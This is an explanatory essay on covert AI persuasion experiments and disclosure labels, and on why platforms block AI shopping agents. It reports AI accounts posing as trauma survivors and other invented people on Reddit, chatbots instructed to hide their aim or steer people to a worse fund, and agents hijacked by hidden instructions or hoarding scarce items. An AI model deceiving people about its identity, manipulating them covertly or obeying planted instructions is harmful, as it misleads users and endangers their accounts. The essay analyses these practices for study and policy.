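University of Zurich researchers ran the best-known test of hidden agents on a real platform, in Reddit's r/changemyview. People who post an opinion there award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

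The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. Generic replies drew only on the post. For personalised replies, an AI model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. The remaining replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Each time, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after at least ten minutes.

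Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, community-trained replies 9%, and human replies 3%. The difference between personalised and generic replies is far too small to show that profiling people helped.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to a human or an AI. The 3% rate for humans covers everyone who replied to a post, including people who wrote a quick line, while the AI had 16 attempts at every reply. The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The final count was 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or only about 8%, probably in part because it includes comments on deleted posts.

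The experiment had no group of labelled accounts, so it can't show whether secrecy made the comments more persuasive. A delta also doesn't show harm, because the posters had asked strangers to change their minds and some of the arguments may have been good.

The clearest wrong was what the accounts claimed about themselves. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that 43% of the 1,532 comments it analysed claimed an identity or personal experience. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers can't check such stories and usually accept them, since few people would invent one. The instructions to the models also falsely stated that the Reddit users had consented.

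The draft reports that no user suspected AI. This is weak evidence that users couldn't tell, because the community's rules discouraged such accusations in ordinary threads. Reddit's spam filters did better, eventually hiding 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a repost of 404 Media's reporting.

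The researchers later told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unworkable. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise and stop publication. In their statement of 26 April 2025 (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*), they also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics commission. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised to coordinate with communities in future, but it judged the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

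Reddit responded more harshly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. Within days the university announced that the researchers had themselves decided not to publish, as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported.

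### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a much stronger comparison with humans. The study randomly matched 6,923 people with AI or human persuaders for text conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In a separate test, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21p of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with an extra 7p for professional canvassers.

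The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote nearly 300 words at a time and replied within a second. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words per reply and slowed its replies to a minute and a half, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false.

This suggests that a platform could remove much of an agent's advantage over an expert debater by capping the length and speed of its replies. Even under those caps, though, an agent could hold a thousand conversations at once, which a debater can't do.

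The participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI, so this study can't separate the effect of secrecy either. They were also paid to take part, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, whereas people scrolling through a feed can move on. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. If an agent replies to 1,000 people and 50 of them stay for a conversation that moves them by 13 points, the average change across the thousand is only 0.65 points.

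The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and his team surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

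The covert arguments shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The experiment shows that an assistant's occasional covert nudges have little effect, at least on one policy over two months, but not that honesty makes AI more persuasive. The covert chatbot could argue about the policy only when a user mentioned it, which may not have happened often, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The open conversation may have persuaded people more mostly because they received more argument.

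An agent on a social network can post without being asked. The property company's agents can reply to anyone who mentions the park, and 3,000 of them can make the plan look popular. None of these experiments tested that kind of false consensus. Even the Zurich accounts posted little more than one comment per thread, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's figures.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world. That is a good reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about covert campaigns, because platforms miss many hidden accounts and outsiders can't measure the influence of accounts nobody has found.

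### The same words with and without a label

The claim that labels help is easier to test, because researchers can show people identical text and change only the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and showed the rest no label.

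The arguments raised support by almost 10 points on average. The AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a similar test with live conversations in July 2026, a week before the EU's disclosure rule for chatbots took effect. They assigned 1,500 British adults to talk to the same persuasive chatbot under different conditions.

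| What people saw | Average change in view, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label could add little information, because at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI. On a social network, where an account may pass for a neighbour, people would learn something new from a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their results don't cover social network feeds.

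In the experiment, revealing the chatbot's aim halved its effect. Residents might likewise learn much more from a label saying "run for a company that wants to build on the park" than from one saying only "AI". But the disclosure also quoted the chatbot's instruction to hide its purpose, which would make most people suspicious. A real operator would either describe the agent's purpose more blandly or lie about it.

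An experiment on financial advice was less encouraging. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that 3,700 people chose between two index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. Perhaps they became suspicious but still couldn't work out which fund was better.

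Labeling an agent as AI may even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more.

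### Trust, belief and personal experience

AI labels affect trust more consistently than they affect persuasion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. In a British survey experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a label made people think a text was less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy it described, but did not significantly change their support for the policy.

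These results are consistent if people think less of the author but still judge the argument on its merits. Most of the persuasion experiments used arguments full of facts, which a reader can weigh without knowing who wrote them. Gallegos and her co-authors suggest that an AI label might matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals.

That is a serious gap, because readers value reviews and personal stories, such as the one posted on Reddit by an invented survivor, mainly for the experience behind them. The existing experiments may therefore underestimate the effect of labels on such posts, though this would need testing.

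A label can also do harm, because it can lower trust in a true statement as easily as in a false one. People who need accurate advice from a public health agent might stop reading it.

People also have to notice the label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text barely changed its ratings. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled version reported that it had mentioned a source. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where a banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation, almost 98% remembered the label.

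### What people conclude from a missing label

When a network labels some agents, people may assume that any unlabelled account is human. Earlier research on warnings about disputed posts found an "implied truth effect", in which posts without a warning gained credibility because others had one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persisted after researchers explained the labelling policy. The effect probably carries over to AI labels to some extent, although these labels concern who wrote a post rather than whether it is true.

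How misleading a missing label is depends on compliance. If agents write a share *a* of all posts and label a share *c* of those, the chance that an unlabelled post comes from an agent is

*a*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *ac*).

Suppose agents write 20% of posts. If the agents label 30% of their posts, about 15% of the unlabelled posts come from agents. If they label 90%, the figure falls to 2.4%. Better compliance protects most readers, but it also gives them good reason to trust an unlabelled post, so a dishonest operator gains more by leaving the label off.

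Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for what share of AI-run accounts carry the labels that the rules require. A researcher would need to know how many such accounts exist, including the hidden ones. None of the 34 Zurich accounts followed r/changemyview's disclosure rule, but the researchers had chosen to break it. In 2025, the publication Indicator uploaded 516 posts with AI-generated pictures and video to several large networks, and only about 30% received a label. That test measured how well the networks labelled files, not whether operators label their accounts.

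Researchers could get a better figure by starting with accounts they know are automated, such as the spam bots in the NATO centre's experiment, and counting how many had a bot label. This would give a compliance rate for spam bots, which is probably lower than the rate for honest personal agents.

### The right not to be deceived

Many supporters of labels would still want them even if further experiments confirmed that labels don't change anyone's views. They believe that people have a right not to be deceived about whom they are dealing with, whether or not the deception does measurable harm. A stranger who reads Maria's diary and puts it back has wronged her, even if she never finds out.

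The university weighed the risk to users against the value of the results. The moderators replied that people hadn't come to the community to talk to AI or to be experimented on. That objection would still stand even if every user had left unharmed or better informed.

On this view, a label that doesn't make an AI's argument less convincing hasn't failed, because people who know an AI wrote the argument and still find it convincing have made up their own minds. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But a label alone may not be enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to conceal its aim, so people who saw only the AI label were still misled about something important.

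Critics can fairly reply that silence isn't always deception. Politicians use speechwriters, and nobody expects a human to write every post on a weather account. If Maria's agent tidies up her opinion of a grinder she owns, the review is still largely hers. The right is strongest against an agent that claims to have lived a human life, or denies being software when someone sincerely asks. It is also strong in a community that promises its members human company. It gives much less support to labeling every post that software helped to write.

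The duty falls first on the operator, who creates the deception. The platform's share depends on what it has led people to expect. A network contributes to the false impression if it advertises that its users are real people or designs agents' accounts to look just like human ones. But a right not to be deceived doesn't determine how many real people a platform may wrongly label as agents to protect that right, so the harms of enforcement still matter.

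### A field trial that could settle more of this

A decisive trial would take place in real communities whose moderators and members had agreed to it. Everyone would know that agents might be present during the next three months, much as patients in a drug trial know they might get a placebo. The researchers would randomly assign whole communities to have agents' posts labeled or unlabeled, because a label on one post can change how people read the others.

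| Communities | Agents present | What members see |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Ordinary posts |
| B | Yes | No labels |
| C | Yes | An "AI" label on every agent |
| D | Yes | An "AI" label on half the agents |
| E | Yes | An "AI" label, plus who runs each agent and what they want |

Comparing A with B would show whether hidden agents do harm, and comparing B with C would show whether labels reduce that harm. In D, the researchers could check whether unlabelled agents gained credibility. They should include true and false claims on harmless subjects, since a useful label would reduce belief in the false claims but not in the true ones. They should also include personal stories, with members' agreement and without invented trauma. Finally, they should measure trust in posts by real people.

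The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly 16*σ*² ÷ *δ*² people in each, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome and *δ* is the size of that difference. With a standard deviation of 25 points, close to what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results imply, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2,500 people per group. But members of a community influence one another, so each adds less information. If the researchers survey 100 people per community and the correlation between members is 0.02, they need about three times as many people. That comes to roughly 75 communities per group, or 375 communities and 37,500 people across all five groups.

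Asking for consent would make members more alert than usual, so the trial might underestimate the harm to people who suspect nothing. Researchers could partly offset this by waiting several weeks before introducing the agents. They would also need the platform's help to recruit so many communities and display the labels. Before the trial begins, they should get the platform's written agreement that they can publish the results.

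## Whether blocking agents protects users or the platform's own business

Companies that block agents usually say they are protecting their customers. Many also sell advertising that agents skip, or offer their own agent. Protecting customers and protecting the company's business can lead to the same block, and a company may well have both motives. The difference matters to customers because a marketplace might owe them a block that keeps thieves out of their accounts, but it can't owe them one that only protects its advertising income.

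### The blocks of autumn 2026

Several companies besides Amazon also turned agents away. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) reports that by mid-October The Verge had collected refusals from Yelp, Delta Air Lines and two large financial companies. Users also complained that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents.

| Company | What it refuses or interrupts | Reason it gave |
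|---|---|---|
| Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses | Agents that have not paid for its data licensing programme | Payment for data |
| Delta Air Lines | Ticket bookings by agents | It has no connection that outside agents can book through |
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents that use a customer's login and read the screen to move money | Account security |
| Charles Schwab, a stockbroker | Agents that log in to clients' accounts | Account security |
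| eBay | Unapproved agents that place orders without human review, and unauthorised scraping | Keeping the experience that buyers and sellers expect |
| Walmart and Zillow, a property site | Some visits by agents they are willing to admit | General anti-bot tools caught them by accident |

Yelp's reason is openly commercial, since paying for a licence doesn't make an agent any safer. It may still be fair. Yelp spends money collecting and moderating reviews, and if an agent summarises them for Maria, she doesn't see the adverts that fund that work.

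Delta may not have banned AI agents. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article, says the airline told TechCrunch that it had no system for bookings made by agents, but did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking particular ones.

JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, gave the most specific security reason for blocking agents. He objected to agents that use shared credentials and read information off the screen to transfer money, and warned that customers who hand over their credentials could be liable for what the agent does. American rules on electronic transfers give that warning some support, because they generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if it was made by someone the customer gave access to her account, unless she had already told the bank to stop that person.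 It is unclear how the rule applies to an agent, which is not a person.

JPMorgan also has money at stake. In 2025 Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, agreed to pay the bank for access to customers' data. An agent that logs in as the customer can read much of the same data for free. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, has said that his company is also blocking unauthorised logins (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

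eBay changed its user agreement early in 2026 to ban "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" unless eBay has approved it, as Shopifreaks' *eBay bans unapproved agentic shopping bots from its platform* (2026) reports. That rule doesn't explain what happened to one Muse user in November. For several weeks Muse had sent him a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay, which involved no orders at all, and then it lost access. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, reports that eBay denied having a blanket ban and said it blocks unauthorised scraping, but did not explain why it had stopped Muse.

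Walmart is one of Meta's shopping partners, yet its checks that visitors are human sometimes interrupt Muse at checkout. Walmart says it did not design them to block the agent. Zillow admits that its defences against scraping sometimes stop agents it permits. Accidents like these may be common. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey of 11,100 landing pages by a company that sells scraping tools, found that 12.7% of sites name AI crawlers in their robots.txt files, while another 27.2% exclude them without naming them, by telling all bots to stay away. The survey covers crawlers and robots.txt requests, so it is only a rough guide to how often sites turn away shopping agents.

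### The 155 apps that refused Doubao

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, makes a phone assistant called Doubao that operates other apps by reading the screen and tapping it. ByteDance created a protocol for app owners to declare whether they accept this. On 14 October 2026, it published the names of 155 apps whose owners had refused, according to *Muse豆包遭集体“拉黑”，AI还能替我办事吗？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 智东西.

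Tencent owns 66 of these apps, including the messaging service WeChat and the game Honor of Kings. Alibaba owns another 23, including the shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay. Together, the two companies account for 57% of the 155 refusals. Each may have made a single decision for all its apps, in which case the refusals reflect far fewer than 155 judgements about risk.

Security could explain some of these blocks. Alipay moves money, and a game has good reason to keep out software that plays on people's behalf. Security is a weaker explanation for the block on Alibaba's map app. Alibaba also has its own agent, Qwen Go, which does tasks inside Taobao and Alipay, such as claiming a refund when a price drops, so it evidently thinks some agents are safe enough for those apps. It could argue that it can test and repair its own agent, but not ByteDance's.

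An unnamed industry insider told 智东西 that security was the surface reason and companies were really fighting over traffic, but an anonymous opinion is weak evidence. The list is more useful because ByteDance had openly asked for permission, so these companies weren't objecting to an agent that hid its identity.

### How often agents go wrong

Researchers have measured some security risks much better than others, and the best figures are for hijacking by hidden instructions. In August 2025 Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 attempted attacks, which succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, and said that even this was a meaningful risk. Anthropic was testing its own products and used different attacks in the two rounds. In WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Meta researchers, agents started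 to follow planted instructions in up to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's whole task in no more than 17%.

The number of people harmed also depends on how often agents encounter such instructions. Suppose agents carry out *N* tasks a week and load *k* pages per task. If a share *h* of pages contains a hidden instruction, and each instruction succeeds with probability *s*, the expected number of hijackings a week is about *Nkhs*. With three million tasks, 100 pages per task and a hidden instruction on one page in 100,000, agents would encounter 3,000 hidden instructions a week. About 30 of them would succeed at a success rate of 1%, and about 700 at 23.6%.

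A marketplace can lower *h* for any agent that visits by scanning its own listings. A bank can't protect agents by scanning its own pages, because an agent may pick up the instruction from an email or another website before it reaches the bank. A hijacked agent might also empty a savings account, which is far worse than adding a grinder to a basket. JPMorgan and Schwab therefore have a much stronger security case for blocking agents than eBay does, and eBay's case is stronger at checkout than on its public listings.

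Ordinary mistakes are a weaker reason for a ban. In Microsoft's simulated Magentic Marketplace (2025), shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has complained that many outside agents give shoppers inaccurate prices, delivery times and stock levels, according to Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025). Amazon could correct many of those errors by giving agents accurate data. The mistakes also mainly affect Maria, who can decide whether the time she saves is worth getting a slightly worse grinder.

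An agent can also harm other shoppers even when nobody has hijacked it. The RealReal sells second-hand designer goods, so it often has only one of an item. The Verge found in October that Muse could stop other shoppers from buying an item by repeatedly adding it to its user's cart. The RealReal then updated its bot defences. A platform has a good reason to stop this, though limiting how often one account can re-add the same item would probably be enough.

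The evidence on fraud is much thinner. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that American banks detected agents that entered customers' accounts or attempted transactions in breach of policy. But a transfer can breach a bank's policy and still be what the customer wanted. Axios reported that some agents seemed to have exceeded their instructions, which would be more serious. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). To judge the danger, outsiders would need to compare losses per thousand agent sessions with losses per thousand ordinary ones, which the banks are best placed to calculate.

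### Skipped adverts and in-house agents

The most direct evidence of an advertising motive comes from Cloudflare. Since 15 September 2026, websites new to its network have by default blocked agents, but not search crawlers, on pages with adverts. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that an advert signals that the site's owner "meant for a person to land there and see it". A hijacked agent is no less dangerous on a page without adverts, so security can't explain why the default depends on them. Site owners can change the default, and it doesn't show what any particular marketplace wants.

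Agents may reduce a marketplace's advertising revenue by avoiding sponsored products as well as by not viewing adverts. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave AI models simulated shopping pages and found that a "sponsored" tag made the models less likely to choose a product. If that holds on real sites, sellers whose customers mostly use agents will have little reason to pay for a sponsored listing.

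Amazon expects Perplexity and Meta to have its permission before their agents enter its store, but it didn't hold its own agent, Buy for Me, to that standard. Buy for Me, introduced in April 2025, lets Amazon's customers buy other brands' goods from those brands' own websites. In January 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out by email. Amazon did identify its agent, because orders came from an email address that named the service.

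eBay's ban on unapproved agents would cover Buy for Me too, as EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* points out. eBay launched its own shopping agent in May 2025, and says it is working with OpenAI to make its listings available through outside agents (Value Added Resource's *eBay Encourages Buyers & Sellers To Use AI For The Holidays*). Choosing partners one at a time lets eBay check each agent properly, but it also lets eBay bargain over commission and over how the agent presents its listings. If OpenAI's agents got in by passing a security test, eBay could publish the test and let Meta take it.

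### WhatsApp's exclusion of rival chatbots

Meta said in early October 2026 that turning away a personal agent amounts to turning away the customer it acts for. Its messaging service, WhatsApp, had blocked rival AI assistants that January.

People used to be able to message ChatGPT, or smaller assistants such as Luzia, like any other WhatsApp contact. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms for business users to exclude general-purpose assistants. From 15 January 2026, Meta AI was the only such assistant left on WhatsApp, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (2026).

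Italy's competition authority, which was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, acted first. It widened the case to cover the new terms and, in December 2025, imposed interim measures, which apply while the investigation continues (escadas, in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*). That month, the European Commission opened a separate investigation that excluded Italy to avoid duplicating the work.

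In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rivals for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee would keep them out much as the ban had, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal. It faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. The order can last until June 2029 but lapses earlier if the investigation ends first. The investigation has no deadline. The interim measures from the Commission and the Italian authority do not decide whether Meta broke the law.

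The Commission has since published its full reasoning. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The rejection of the second argument suggests that European regulators will examine large platforms' claims about server load instead of accepting them.

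The WhatsApp case still differs from Maria's. An assistant on WhatsApp answers messages people send it and doesn't sign in to their accounts or spend their money, so Meta had less of a security argument than a bank would. The order also rests on a preliminary finding that Meta has dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023 (Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*). A regulator would struggle to show the same of Yelp, whose licence fee would otherwise raise a similar question. Meta fairly objects that some of the world's largest companies now use a paid service for free. That objection is stronger against OpenAI than against Luzia, and a fee based on the cost of carrying the messages might have been fair to both.

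### What a suspended user is owed

In early October Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out an agent called Instinct. He had just listed an old blazer on eBay when the company emailed him that someone might have accessed his account without permission. More than 20 new listings had quickly appeared, and eBay removed them, reset his password and locked the account, according to Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026).

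eBay reacted sensibly to what it could see, since a thief who had taken over an account might behave in the same way. But its email considered only the possibility of a hacker. It advised Wennerberg to run antivirus software, which doesn't help someone whose own agent caused the alarm.

Other users have reported that eBay banned them for using an AI assistant, and that Google suspended accounts connected to Muse for "suspicious activity". These reports give only the users' side, so it is hard to tell how many of them broke other rules. Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, openly threatened to ban anyone who experimented with the kind of automation OpenClaw offers.

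In the EU, the Digital Services Act's rules on giving reasons and hearing appeals apply when a platform restricts someone because information they provided is illegal or breaks its terms. The rules would probably cover the removal of Wennerberg's listings. If Maria's agent only browsed, a marketplace could argue that she had provided no information, so it owed her no explanation for locking her account. Professional sellers have more protection. Under a 2019 EU regulation, a platform must give them reasons by the time a suspension takes effect, and usually 30 days' notice before it closes an account for good. American users depend mostly on the platform's own terms of service.

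A fair procedure would separate Maria from her agent wherever possible, which is easy if the agent has its own credential. If the agent is using her session, the marketplace could pause new purchases and posts while it asks her what happened. It should ask by text message or through another channel the agent can't use, because an agent with access to her email might reply for her.

The notice should describe the activity, for example "24 listings in two minutes on Tuesday afternoon", and name the rule it may have broken. It doesn't need to explain how the marketplace detected the agent. Maria could answer that she did it herself, that her agent did it, or that she doesn't recognise it. If it was her agent, the marketplace could turn the listings into drafts for her to approve. A thief could also claim to be her agent, so she should have to prove her identity before the pause ends. A bank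 should lock the account before asking, because it may not be able to recover a transfer.

If the marketplace decides against a user, a person should review the decision within a few days. Until then, she should still be able to follow existing orders, request refunds, answer buyers and withdraw money she is owed. For a first breach, the marketplace might bar her from using agents for a month. Closing her account makes sense if she commits fraud or keeps evading the rules, but not if she only tried a new app.

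### Tests that would separate the motives

A platform's behaviour is better evidence of its motive than its announcements.

| Test | What a security motive predicts | What a business motive predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the platform's own agent with outside ones | All must meet the same standards | The platform exempts its own agent |
| Send an agent that identifies itself and accepts limits | The platform admits it, at least for low-risk tasks | The platform still refuses |
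| Offer to pay | Payment alone changes nothing | Payment secures entry |
| Compare public pages with the checkout | Rules are stricter where an agent can spend money | Rules are stricter where there are adverts or valuable data |
| Match an excluded agent with an admitted partner that is equally safe | Both get in | Only the partner gets in |

On the evidence so far, Yelp's policy is commercial by the payment test, and Alibaba refused an agent that had asked openly. eBay's treatment of the watch digest looks more commercial than its rule about unreviewed orders. The banks have a stronger case, because they object to a particular way of logging in. Their case depends on whether they will let customers give an agent limited access through the bank's own sign-in page.

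Some of these tests can mislead. For example, a platform's own agent never has to ask for the customer's password, so it automatically meets a rule against sharing passwords. It would be fairer to compare agents by their wrong orders and successful hijackings per thousand tasks than by written rules. The equal-connection rule in Warner's AI AGENT Act would make part of this test a legal duty.

Independent testers could study which agents a marketplace blocks by sending it the same agent many times, choosing at random whether the agent identifies itself on each visit and whether it reads listings or tries to buy. With 400 visits of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of ten percentage points in how often the marketplace blocks them. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a site states what agents may do there, so that the site can focus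 on blocking agents that disobey. A site that published such a file and still blocked obedient agents would find it hard to justify the blocking on security grounds.

To prove its good faith, a platform could admit identified agents for a random 5% of the customers who want to use one, then publish the effect on fraud, refunds, server load and advertising income. If fraud rose, the platform would have a solid defence for blocking agents. If only advertising income fell and the platform restored the block anyway, customers would know it was protecting that income.

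Regulators can also demand internal documents, like those the FTC quotes in its case against Ticketmaster. Emails from the week a platform decided to block an agent might show whether its security team or its advertising team asked for the block.
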